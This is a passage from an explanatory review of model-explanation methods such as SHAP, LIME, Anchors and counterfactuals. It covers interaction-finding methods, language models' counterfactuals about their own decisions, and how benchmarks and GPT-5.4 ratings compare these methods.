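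### Finding words that work together

One score per word is a poor summary of a phrase like "not slow" or "never fails", where one word's effect depends on the other. SPEX, a method from Kang and colleagues, looks for combinations of words that matter together. It assumes that only a few combinations have much influence, so it can fail if the output depends on a great many. It chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal, so it can identify the influential combinations without testing every possible one. SPEX can handle about 1,000 features, whereas earlier methods for interactions handled about 20.

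SPEX still needs about 20,000 queries for 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this roughly tenfold. Butler and colleagues noticed that when a large combination of words matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too, a pattern that boosted trees learn well. ProxySPEX trains such trees to predict the language model's output on masked text, then extracts the interactions from the trees. They tested it with 2 to 8 times n·log₂(n) queries for n features, or about 1,300 to 5,300 when n is 100.

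Both studies judged explanations by how well they predicted the model's output when random words were masked. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score words separately. Butler and colleagues report that SHAP had an R² below zero in the earlier tests, meaning its predictions were worse than always predicting the average output.

That result is a good reason not to use SHAP scores to predict outputs for half-masked text, but it doesn't mean that SHAP divided the credit wrongly. SHAP's formula has to match the model's output for the full sentence and the fully altered one, whereas most random masks hide about half the words. In the "not slow" example, SHAP's scores are exact, yet their R² over the four versions of the sentence is 0 with deletion and −1 with replacement.

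Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people, which removed any reason to pull the lever. The model still answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave its most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which is consistent with the model answering the original puzzle. This is a useful clue for debugging, but a single case with no known correct explanation can't confirm the diagnosis.

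*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which also trains trees on the model's outputs. It then estimates the trees' errors and can use the estimate to correct its scores. Across 54 datasets, including text, images and tables, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX with few queries and lower errors than the previous best method with many. The correction reliably improves scores for single features, but for larger combinations it can add more noise than it removes. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. The reported errors measure how accurately a method computes the chosen scores, so a low error doesn't show that masking was a sensible way to remove a word.

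Comparisons of ordinary SHAP and LIME on text also depend on how the test removes words. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) replaces two standard tests that remove whole tokens with versions that only partly disturb each token, citing evidence that the originals measure faithfulness inaccurately. Its other faithfulness tests still drop or mask whole tokens. On film reviews, DeepLIFT, which isn't model-agnostic, did best overall on faithfulness, particularly on the two replacement tests. SHAP's explanations matched people's own reasons most closely.

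### What Anchors favours on text

On text, an anchor is a set of words, and the default implementation looks for the shortest set that is precise enough. According to *A Sea of Words*, it tests a set by keeping those words and giving every other word a one-half probability of being replaced by a marker for unknown words. The 2018 paper on Anchors described substituting similar words of the same grammatical type, but the released code doesn't do this. The marker is equivalent to deletion for a classifier that only counts known words, but a language model receives sentences full of gaps.

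*A Sea of Words* gives a theoretical analysis of an idealised version of Anchors that tries every possible set of words. For a linear classifier that gives rarer words more weight, this version ranks words by their coefficient multiplied by their rarity, then adds them in that order until the anchor is precise enough. It correctly leaves out words that count against the prediction, but a short anchor made of rare words may apply to very few other texts. In experiments with neural networks, Anchors chose words in a similar way, with the model's gradient in place of the coefficient.

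Anchors can also omit a necessary word because the word is repeated too often in the text. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive only if it contains both "great" and "food", and a review contains "great" five times and "food" once. Anchors replaces or keeps each occurrence independently, so at least one "great" survives in 31 of 32 altered copies. The anchor "food" then has a precision of 0.97, which passes the usual threshold of 0.95, so the explanation leaves out "great". LIME doesn't have this problem because it removes all occurrences of a word at once.

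When a prediction is easy, several short anchors may be precise enough. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) reports that the default implementation then picks one at random. A word's absence from such an anchor is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't need it.

### Counterfactuals that a model writes about itself

A user can ask a language model how the input would have to change for it to answer differently. Testing whether the suggested change is valid takes one query, which should be in a new conversation so that the earlier answer can't influence the result. It is harder to test whether the change is minimal, because nobody can search every possible text for a smaller one.

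Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by describing small tables in words. One task was to predict from someone's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. There were only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers could run each model on all of them and find the nearest real counterfactual. They tested seven models on this task and on similar ones about house prices and heart disease.

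When the models had no instruction to keep changes small, their counterfactuals were usually valid but changed the inputs much more than necessary. Those from OpenAI's o3 were always valid, but on heart disease they overshot the nearest valid counterfactual by half the width of the dataset on average. To make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest possible value for every feature in 46% of cases. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little, and average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, 15% of the replies were exactly minimal, up from 3% without the instruction.

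Several checks support this result. Llama 3.3 70B gave similar results across 20 wordings of each request. Unstable predictions were not the main cause of its failures, since 91% of its invalid counterfactuals on the income task stayed invalid under all 50 wordings of the prediction question. The reasoning models could also compare distances almost perfectly. Mayne and colleagues read a sample of one reasoning model's written reasoning and found that the model discussed the classifier as if it were another system and didn't try to predict its own answers. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages may not apply to current models.

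Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama and Qwen models on ordinary text. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model's counterfactuals changed its own prediction 4% of the time, compared with 89% for the largest. Across the experiments, each doubling in model size raised this success rate by about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between success rate and general ability, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and most of the improvement in the 2026 study came below that size.

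High validity doesn't make these counterfactuals informative. In one example from the 2026 study, the counterfactual changes a "dull, predictable" film into an "engaging, enjoyable" one and rewrites the rest of the sentence too. The new sentence gets the opposite label, but a reader can't tell which change was necessary. Kalyvas and colleagues also asked models to list the important words first and then change only those. The edits usually became smaller and closer to the passages people had marked as important, but they didn't consistently change the prediction more often. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, the success rate fell from 94% to 83%.

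It is more reliable to treat the model's reply as a first draft. A program can query the model on the edited text, then undo the edits one at a time for as long as the prediction stays changed. This removes unnecessary edits and checks the model's actual behavior at each step, though it doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change.

### SHAP on a language model's internal features

Some researchers apply SHAP to a language model's internal features instead of its input words. They find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, using sentences from film reviews.

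They trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a sentence's sentiment from GPT-2's internal features, and used SHAP to explain the probes. They then increased each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. Across 116 features, the correlation between the size of the SHAP scores and the size of these effects was 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. For the direction of the effects, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither clearly different from zero.

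The failure on direction may come largely from averaging. The study averaged each feature's positive and negative SHAP scores over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, that average equals the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's mean value in those sentences and its mean value in 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the sign of the difference is mostly chance. The probe's weights don't have this problem, and they correlated at 0.41 with the direction of the effects. SHAP scores for single sentences also did slightly better than chance, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.09 when Xie and Al-Moubayed removed active features one at a time.

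The study also used SHAP to explain a probe but measured effects by intervening on GPT-2. A SHAP score can be right about the probe even if GPT-2 uses the feature differently or not at all. This mismatch doesn't arise when SHAP explains a model's response to words or table columns, because it queries the model itself. The low correlations therefore aren't evidence that SHAP gets directions wrong on ordinary inputs, but they are a good reason not to treat an explanation of a probe as an explanation of the language model, even when several methods agree. On the neural probe, SHAP and two gradient methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than any of them correlated with the effects in GPT-2.

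## Reading the benchmark comparisons

Benchmarks score several explanation methods on the same models and data, but their results can conflict even when the test cases are almost the same. Two well-known benchmarks both tested explanations of a logistic regression trained on the Adult income data. LIME was far more faithful than SHAP in one and less faithful in the other. The two teams defined a right answer differently and ran LIME with different settings.

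### OpenXAI

The benchmark that favoured LIME is OpenXAI, which Agarwal and colleagues released in 2022. It covers one synthetic dataset and seven real ones, on credit, income, reoffending, diabetes and heart disease. Each dataset comes with two trained models, a logistic regression and a neural network with two layers of 100 units. OpenXAI compares LIME and SHAP with four methods that use the model's gradients, and with random scores. It doesn't cover Anchors or counterfactuals. The models are small by today's standards, and the benchmark's results are now most useful for showing how the choice of measure affects which method ranks first.

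This table gives the results for logistic regression on HELOC, the home-equity credit data. Lower figures in the last column mean more stable explanations.

| Method | Random sampling? | Rank correlation with ground truth | Sensitivity to tiny input changes (log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| integrated gradients | no | 1.000 | 1.25 |
| plain gradient | no | 1.000 | 2.75 |
| gradient × input | no | 0.291 | 2.75 |
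| SmoothGrad | yes | 1.000 | 10.00 |
| LIME | yes | 0.946 | 9.86 |
| SHAP | yes | 0.291 | 9.68 |

Random scores had a rank correlation of 0.002, so SHAP scored above chance but far below LIME. The gap was wider on the German credit data, where LIME scored 0.995 and SHAP scored −0.001.

### Why SHAP lost

The ground truth in this test is the model's coefficients. The plain gradient scores perfectly because the gradient of a logistic regression is its coefficients multiplied by a single positive number, which leaves their order unchanged. SHAP instead computes roughly the coefficient times the feature's distance from a reference value, usually the feature's average. Here the reference was probably zero, since SHAP tied with gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's own value.

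The result for integrated gradients also depended on OpenXAI switching off the method's usual last step, which multiplies its average gradients by the input's distance from the reference. With that step on and an all-zero reference, integrated gradients would have ranked the features of a logistic regression exactly as gradient × input does, and scored 0.291 instead of 1.

A two-feature lender shows how two rankings can both be right. Suppose it scores applicants as

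score = 3 · (years in current job) + 2 · (savings in thousands of pounds)

The average applicant has seven years and £4,000, and the person to be explained has eight years and £10,000.

| Question | Job | Savings | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would one more year, or another £1,000, add? | 3 | 2 | job |
| Why does she score 15 points more than the average applicant? | 3 | 12 | savings |
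| Why does she score 44 points more than someone with neither? | 24 | 20 | job |

OpenXAI would use the first row as the ground truth. SHAP with the average applicant as its reference gives the second row. Its rank correlation with the first row would be −1, the worst possible, even though savings account for 12 of the 15 points. A SHAP user who wanted to know the effect of another year in the job would be just as wrong to use the second row.

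The first row also depends on units. If the lender recorded savings in tens of thousands of pounds, the coefficient would be 20 and savings would rank first, while the SHAP scores would stay the same. OpenXAI deals with this by scaling every feature to run from 0 to 1, so each coefficient measures the effect of moving a feature across its whole range.

A more basic objection is that a logistic regression has the same coefficients for everybody, so a program that ignored the applicant and printed the coefficients would get a perfect score on every test record. The test is fair for questions about slopes, but it doesn't measure whether an explanation identifies what is particular to one person's prediction.

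OpenXAI's PGI measure alters the top-ranked features and records how far the prediction moves. On the Adult neural network, PGI was 0.230 for LIME, 0.068 for SHAP and 0.069 for random scores. This is not clearly independent evidence for LIME, because OpenXAI alters numerical features by adding a little noise, and the effect of a little noise depends mostly on the model's slope. OpenXAI also occasionally flips yes/no features. With an all-zero reference, SHAP gives a score of zero to any feature whose value is 0, however much flipping it would change the prediction. Many columns in one-hot data are 0, which probably also explains SHAP's −0.001 on German credit, where 20 features become 60 columns. SHAP did score higher than LIME on PGI for the German credit neural network, at 0.063 to 0.056.

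OpenXAI also used a non-default version of LIME, which sampled perturbed copies close to the input, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and didn't divide numerical features into ranges. Run this way, LIME estimates slopes from queries. The result is good evidence that LIME can do this on simple models, but not much evidence of how LIME performs as most people run it.

### What the stability scores measured

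On a natural-log scale, the gap between 1.25 for integrated gradients and 9.68 for SHAP is a factor of about 4,600. The table suggests that random sampling explains this gap, which would make it less damning than it looks. The three methods that draw random samples all scored close to 10, while the other three scored below 3. SmoothGrad, which only averages the plain gradient over noisy copies of the input, scored 10.00, compared with 2.75 for the plain gradient.

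For this test, OpenXAI added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the inputs. Dividing the change in the explanation by such a small change in the input greatly magnifies any random variation between runs, and OpenXAI then takes the worst ratio among up to 100 altered inputs. So the figures for LIME (run with 1,000 samples) and SHAP (run with 500) mostly measure run-to-run variation. A user can't infer from them how much the explanations of two similar applicants would differ if both used plenty of samples.

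Some of the neural network results are stranger. On the heart disease data, LIME scored 26.56 and randomly generated explanations scored only 11.76, which would make LIME much the less stable of the two. The measure divides by the size of the original explanation, so one likely cause is a few records where the network's output is almost flat and all of LIME's weights are close to zero. A handful of such records can make the average very large, so a median would have been more informative.

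### A benchmark with the opposite result

*Benchmarking and survey of explanation methods for black box models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2023) compares LIME and SHAP with two methods that return rules, Anchors and LORE. The comparison uses a logistic regression and two boosted-tree models, XGBoost and CatBoost, on the Adult and German credit data. Each range below covers the results for all three models.

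| Measure | LIME | SHAP | Anchors | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, Adult | 0.96–0.98 | 0.61–0.88 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Fidelity, German credit | 0.98–0.999 | 0.67–0.91 | 0.62–0.80 | 0.98 |
| Correlation with the effect of removing features, Adult | 0.03–0.10 | 0.36–0.44 | not tested | not tested |
| The same, German credit | 0.16–0.34 | 0.19–0.44 | not tested | not tested |
| Instability, Adult | 0.35–24 | 0.03–2.2 | 6.5–27 | 22–30 |
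| Instability, German credit | 2.5–26 | 16–38 | 101–124 | 622–757 |
| Seconds per explanation, Adult | 0.1–0.2 | 0.001–3 | 2–5 | 15–50 |

The result in the third row contradicts OpenXAI. For logistic regression on Adult, SHAP scored 0.38 and LIME 0.10, whereas OpenXAI's rank correlations were 0.319 for SHAP and 0.876 for LIME. Bodria and colleagues removed features in order of importance and correlated the importance scores with the effects of removal on the model. Removing a feature is a large change, and SHAP scores describe large changes. They also ran LIME in its original form.

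This test used only 50 records, and the results varied a lot between them, with standard deviations of up to 0.63. Even so, SHAP's lead is too large to be sampling error on all three Adult models and on XGBoost for German credit. On the other two German credit models, the methods can't be told apart.

The fidelity figures are less useful. Fidelity here is the share of the model's decisions that the explanation reproduces, but SHAP has no surrogate that makes decisions, so Bodria and colleagues trained an extra classifier on the sum of each record's SHAP scores. Exact SHAP scores and a fixed base value add up to the model's output. If the model decides by a cut-off on that output, a cut-off on the sum of the scores reproduces every decision, so a fidelity of 0.61 must come from the extra classifier or from errors in the scores. Bodria and colleagues also write that fidelity was above 90% for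 all methods, but eight of their 24 fidelity figures are lower.

Anchors' low fidelity on German credit may also come from its minimum precision, which was set to 0.40, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues usually used 0.95. A rule that has to be right only 40% of the time will often be wrong.

Bodria and colleagues report using three versions of SHAP: the linear version for logistic regression, TreeSHAP for XGBoost and the model-agnostic KernelSHAP only for CatBoost. On the Adult dataset, these took 0.001, 0.2 and 3 seconds respectively. Bodria and colleagues call SHAP the most efficient method overall, but someone who can only query the model would need KernelSHAP, which took 3 seconds compared with 0.2 for LIME.

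### The same figures read in opposite directions

Naretto, Bodria and colleagues had already reported most of these figures at a 2022 workshop, in *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods*, along with results for the COMPAS reoffending data. They concluded that rule-based methods were the best for tabular data, with LORE "extremely good" on stability and Anchors second. The 2023 paper treats the same numbers as a measure of instability.

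The later reading is correct, because the measure is the one Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed, and a method whose explanations never changed would score zero on it. LORE's scores of 622 to 757 on German credit are therefore the worst in the table. The workshop paper's overall ranking combined fidelity with the reversed stability scores, so its conclusion about rules doesn't stand. Anchors' fidelity on COMPAS was also only 0.22 to 0.67.

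Even with the direction corrected, the comparison isn't fair. The measure doesn't adjust for the size of the scores, so doubling every score in an explanation doubles its instability, and LIME's weights and SHAP's scores can be in different units. A rule has to be converted into a list of numbers before it can be measured, and the choice of conversion affects how far apart two rules appear. The SHAP and LIME columns at least show that neither method is always steadier, since SHAP did better on Adult and LIME did as well or better on German credit.

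Some of the reported figures may also contain clerical errors. Naretto and colleagues give LIME's instability for CatBoost as 2.49, with a standard deviation of 9.91, on both German credit and COMPAS. Results that match to two decimal places on unrelated datasets are probably a copying error. The workshop paper reports that its stability figures come from 50 records, whereas the 2023 paper reports 30.

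### Tests that look for a pattern

One way to avoid arguments about the right scores is to test only for properties that any correct explanation should have. In the 2022 preprint *Compare-xAI*, Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues collected more than 22 such tests from earlier papers and applied them to more than 16 methods. Each test consists of a dataset, a model and an expected pattern, and gives a method a score between 0 and 1.

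In one test, cough and fever play identical roles in a model, so they should get equal scores. Another uses images of handwritten digits, whose edge pixels are always black. A network trained on these images learns not to rely on the edges, and the explanation should reflect that. A third uses a model built to hide a feature and checks whether that feature drops in the ranking. Belaid and colleagues left out tests where two opposite explanations could both be correct.

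In the toy loan model, low debt and no late payments also play identical roles. SHAP gives them equal scores whether it uses an all-zero reference or all eight cases as background, so both versions pass. This is fairer than marking one version wrong for its choice of reference. However, a pattern test detects fewer mistakes, because an explanation that gave both features zero would also pass.

Belaid and colleagues ran every method once, with default settings and no fixed seed, to copy what ordinary users do. That is sensible to measure, but a method that uses random sampling can fail a test by chance, and a single run can't show whether that happened.

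The benchmark then combines the tests into scores for five categories (fidelity, fragility, stability, simplicity and stress) and one overall score. Strictly, one method beats another only if it does at least as well on every test, is never slower, and covers all the same models and types of output. No method passed every test, so the benchmark compares averages instead. These depend heavily on how the tests are weighted. If a method passes six fidelity tests and fails the only fragility test, its average is 0.86 when every test counts equally and 0.5 when the two categories count equally. A user worried about manipulation should look at the fragility score rather than the total.

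### The results side by side

The next table lists these results alongside some from earlier sections. "First" marks the top-ranked method in studies that compared methods, and "none" means the study has no result for that method.

| Test | Model, data and settings | LIME | SHAP | Anchors | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with coefficients (Agarwal and colleagues) | logistic regression, HELOC; LIME close to the input | 0.946, first | 0.291 | none | none |
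| Correlation with the effect of removing features (Bodria and colleagues) | three models, Adult; original LIME | 0.03–0.10 | 0.36–0.44, first | none | none |
| Correlation with the effect of equal shifts (Spieker and colleagues) | 16 models of house prices | 0.71, first | 0.63 | none | none |
| Rules with a counterexample (Ignatiev and colleagues) | boosted trees, German credit | 85.3%, first | none | 99.7% | none |
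| The same | boosted trees, Lending Club | 24.0% | none | 3.0%, first | none |
| Repeated runs (the 2026 k-stability study) | random forest, Churn; fixed background | behind SHAP | first | none | DiCE mostly no better than random, tested as an attribution |
| Small noise in the input (Văduva and colleagues) | tree models, business data; TreeSHAP | 0.52–0.83 | 0.81–0.97, first | none | none |
| Instability between similar inputs (Bodria and colleagues) | XGBoost, German credit; TreeSHAP | 26, first | 38 | 121 | none |
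| Failure after retraining (Black and colleagues) | neural networks | none | none | none | up to 94% |
| Concealing race (Slack and colleagues) | models built to deceive, COMPAS | easier to fool | first | none | none |

In the first three rows, LIME leads when the test makes small or equal changes to the features, and SHAP leads when the test removes them. This pattern is what one would expect from what the two methods compute, and it gives a user a better basis for choosing between them than an average of the three rows would. SHAP leads on stability only with TreeSHAP, or with a small number of features and a fixed background.

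None of the studies in the table covers all four methods. Most of the empty cells are under Anchors and counterfactuals, and recent work has filled few of them. Yu and colleagues' 2026 study of Anchors didn't compare it with other methods. Two 2026 comparisons include DiCE, but the k-stability study didn't test the counterfactuals themselves, and the other relied on ratings by a language model.

### When two explanations disagree

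Practitioners often meet these conflicts in their own work. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, all regular users of methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the methods disagreed. With so small a sample, the true share among similar users could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 94%.

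In the interviews, most participants said that two explanations disagree if they have different top features, rank those features differently, or give them opposite signs. Almost all ignored the sizes of the scores because they knew that LIME's weights and SHAP's scores measure different things. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, compares two lists of top features in the same way as the Variables Stability Index.

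Suppose one explanation ranks income, debt and age in that order, another ranks debt, income and age, and all the signs match.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | features in both top-three lists | 1 |
| Sign agreement | the same, with matching signs | 1 |
| Rank agreement | features in the same position | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | the same position and sign | 0.33 |
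| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of features in the same order | 0.67 |
| Rank correlation | similarity of the whole order | 0.5 |

One could report this pair as agreeing perfectly or as mostly disagreeing. Feature agreement also needs a baseline, because the agreement expected by chance depends on the number of features in the dataset. Two random lists of five features agree on average 22% on HELOC, which has 23 features, but 71% on OpenXAI's version of COMPAS, which has seven.

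Krishna and colleagues applied their measures to six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, whatever the type of model or data. They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which explanation in each pair they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participant used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

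Two explanations can conflict without either being wrong. If an applicant to the two-feature lender has two years fewer in her job than average, SHAP gives her job a score of −6, the effect of that two-year shortfall, and a slope gives it +3, the effect of each extra year. Both are correct. One participant described seeing bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and called this a clear disagreement. That may well have been an error, but the first thing to check is whether the two methods measured the same thing. If they did, for instance because both compare the applicant with the average one, a few direct queries to the model will usually show which is right.

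Agreement proves just as little. Two methods that share a bad reference or the same unrealistic altered inputs can agree and both mislead.

### Ratings by a language model

*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to rate explanations from SHAP, LIME, DiCE and two methods that describe a model as a whole. In the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user, GPT-5.4 rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity and faithfulness. The study collected more than 17,000 sets of ratings on synthetic data and three real datasets.

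SHAP scored highest on faithfulness, 1.65 points above DiCE and 2.23 points above LIME, which scored lowest. DiCE scored highest on clarity and on how much an explanation helps someone act.

The faithfulness ratings don't measure faithfulness, because the judge never queried the model. The judge's prompt contained a description of the task, the type of model, the prediction, some of the person's feature values and the explanation. One prediction reveals almost nothing about how the model behaves. A stronger judge would have the same problem, because the prompt lacks the information needed to assess faithfulness.

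The prompt included the name of the explanation method. GPT-5.4 was presumably trained on a lot of text about SHAP's mathematical guarantees and LIME's instability, so its ratings may reflect the methods' reputations. It also rated explanations of logistic regressions 0.81 points more faithful than explanations of neural networks, as one might guess from the names alone. One could easily test this by swapping the labels, or by putting SHAP's name on a list of random scores, and checking whether the ratings follow the name.

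Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the ratings for SHAP and LIME with the results of a feature-removal test. The correlation was −0.127, so explanations that did better on the test got slightly lower ratings, if anything. The ratings correlated much more strongly with measures of stability, at 0.66 to 0.75. However, SHAP was both more stable and more highly rated than LIME. That difference alone can produce a high correlation, even if the judge can't tell a stable SHAP explanation from an unstable one. They acknowledge that it may account for part of the result.

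They also compared the judge with 48 people and found a correlation of 0.693. This comparison used SHAP and DiCE explanations of a single customer and no LIME explanations, so it can't confirm that LIME deserves to be last. The correlation also pools all eight qualities, so it will be high if people and GPT-5.4 both give higher marks for clarity than for transparency, whichever explanation they are looking at. People ranked the four explanations in nearly the opposite order to GPT-5.4 on helping someone act, where DiCE's lead seems most believable, though four explanations are too few for a firm conclusion. Even perfect agreement wouldn't have been evidence about faithfulness, because neither the people nor GPT-5.4 could query the model being explained.

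Two other language models gave faithfulness ratings broadly similar to GPT-5.4's, with correlations of 0.71 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.57 for Mistral Small 4. The ratings therefore aren't peculiar to GPT-5.4, but they may still be inaccurate, because all three models had the same prompts and were probably trained on much of the same literature.

Ratings like these could still help screen draft explanations for clarity before people see them, because the judge can assess clarity from the explanation alone.

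### Questions to ask of a ranking

1. What counted as the right answer? Find the formula. If it is a coefficient or the effect of a little noise, methods that estimate slopes will win, and that only matters to someone who wants slopes.
2. How would a useless explanation have scored? Look for random scores, and for a single explanation given to everybody. If the study has neither, a high figure may mean very little.
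3. What exactly did the researchers run? "SHAP" can be an exact calculation for trees or an estimate from 500 samples, and "LIME" may or may not divide features into ranges.
4. Is a high score good? Try an extreme case. An explanation that never changes should get the best possible score for stability, and if it would get the worst, someone has misread the scale.
5. Could chance explain the gap? With 50 records per method and a standard deviation of 0.6, a difference in averages of less than about 0.24 is within the range of ordinary sampling error.
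6. Did anyone query the model? If not, the study may be informative about how explanations look to a reader, but not about whether they are faithful.
7. How close is the study to the case at hand? A ranking for a small neural network with 20 inputs may not hold for a boosted-tree model with 300, or for a decision instead of a score. It often takes less effort to run two candidate methods on a hundred of one's own records than to find a benchmark that matches.
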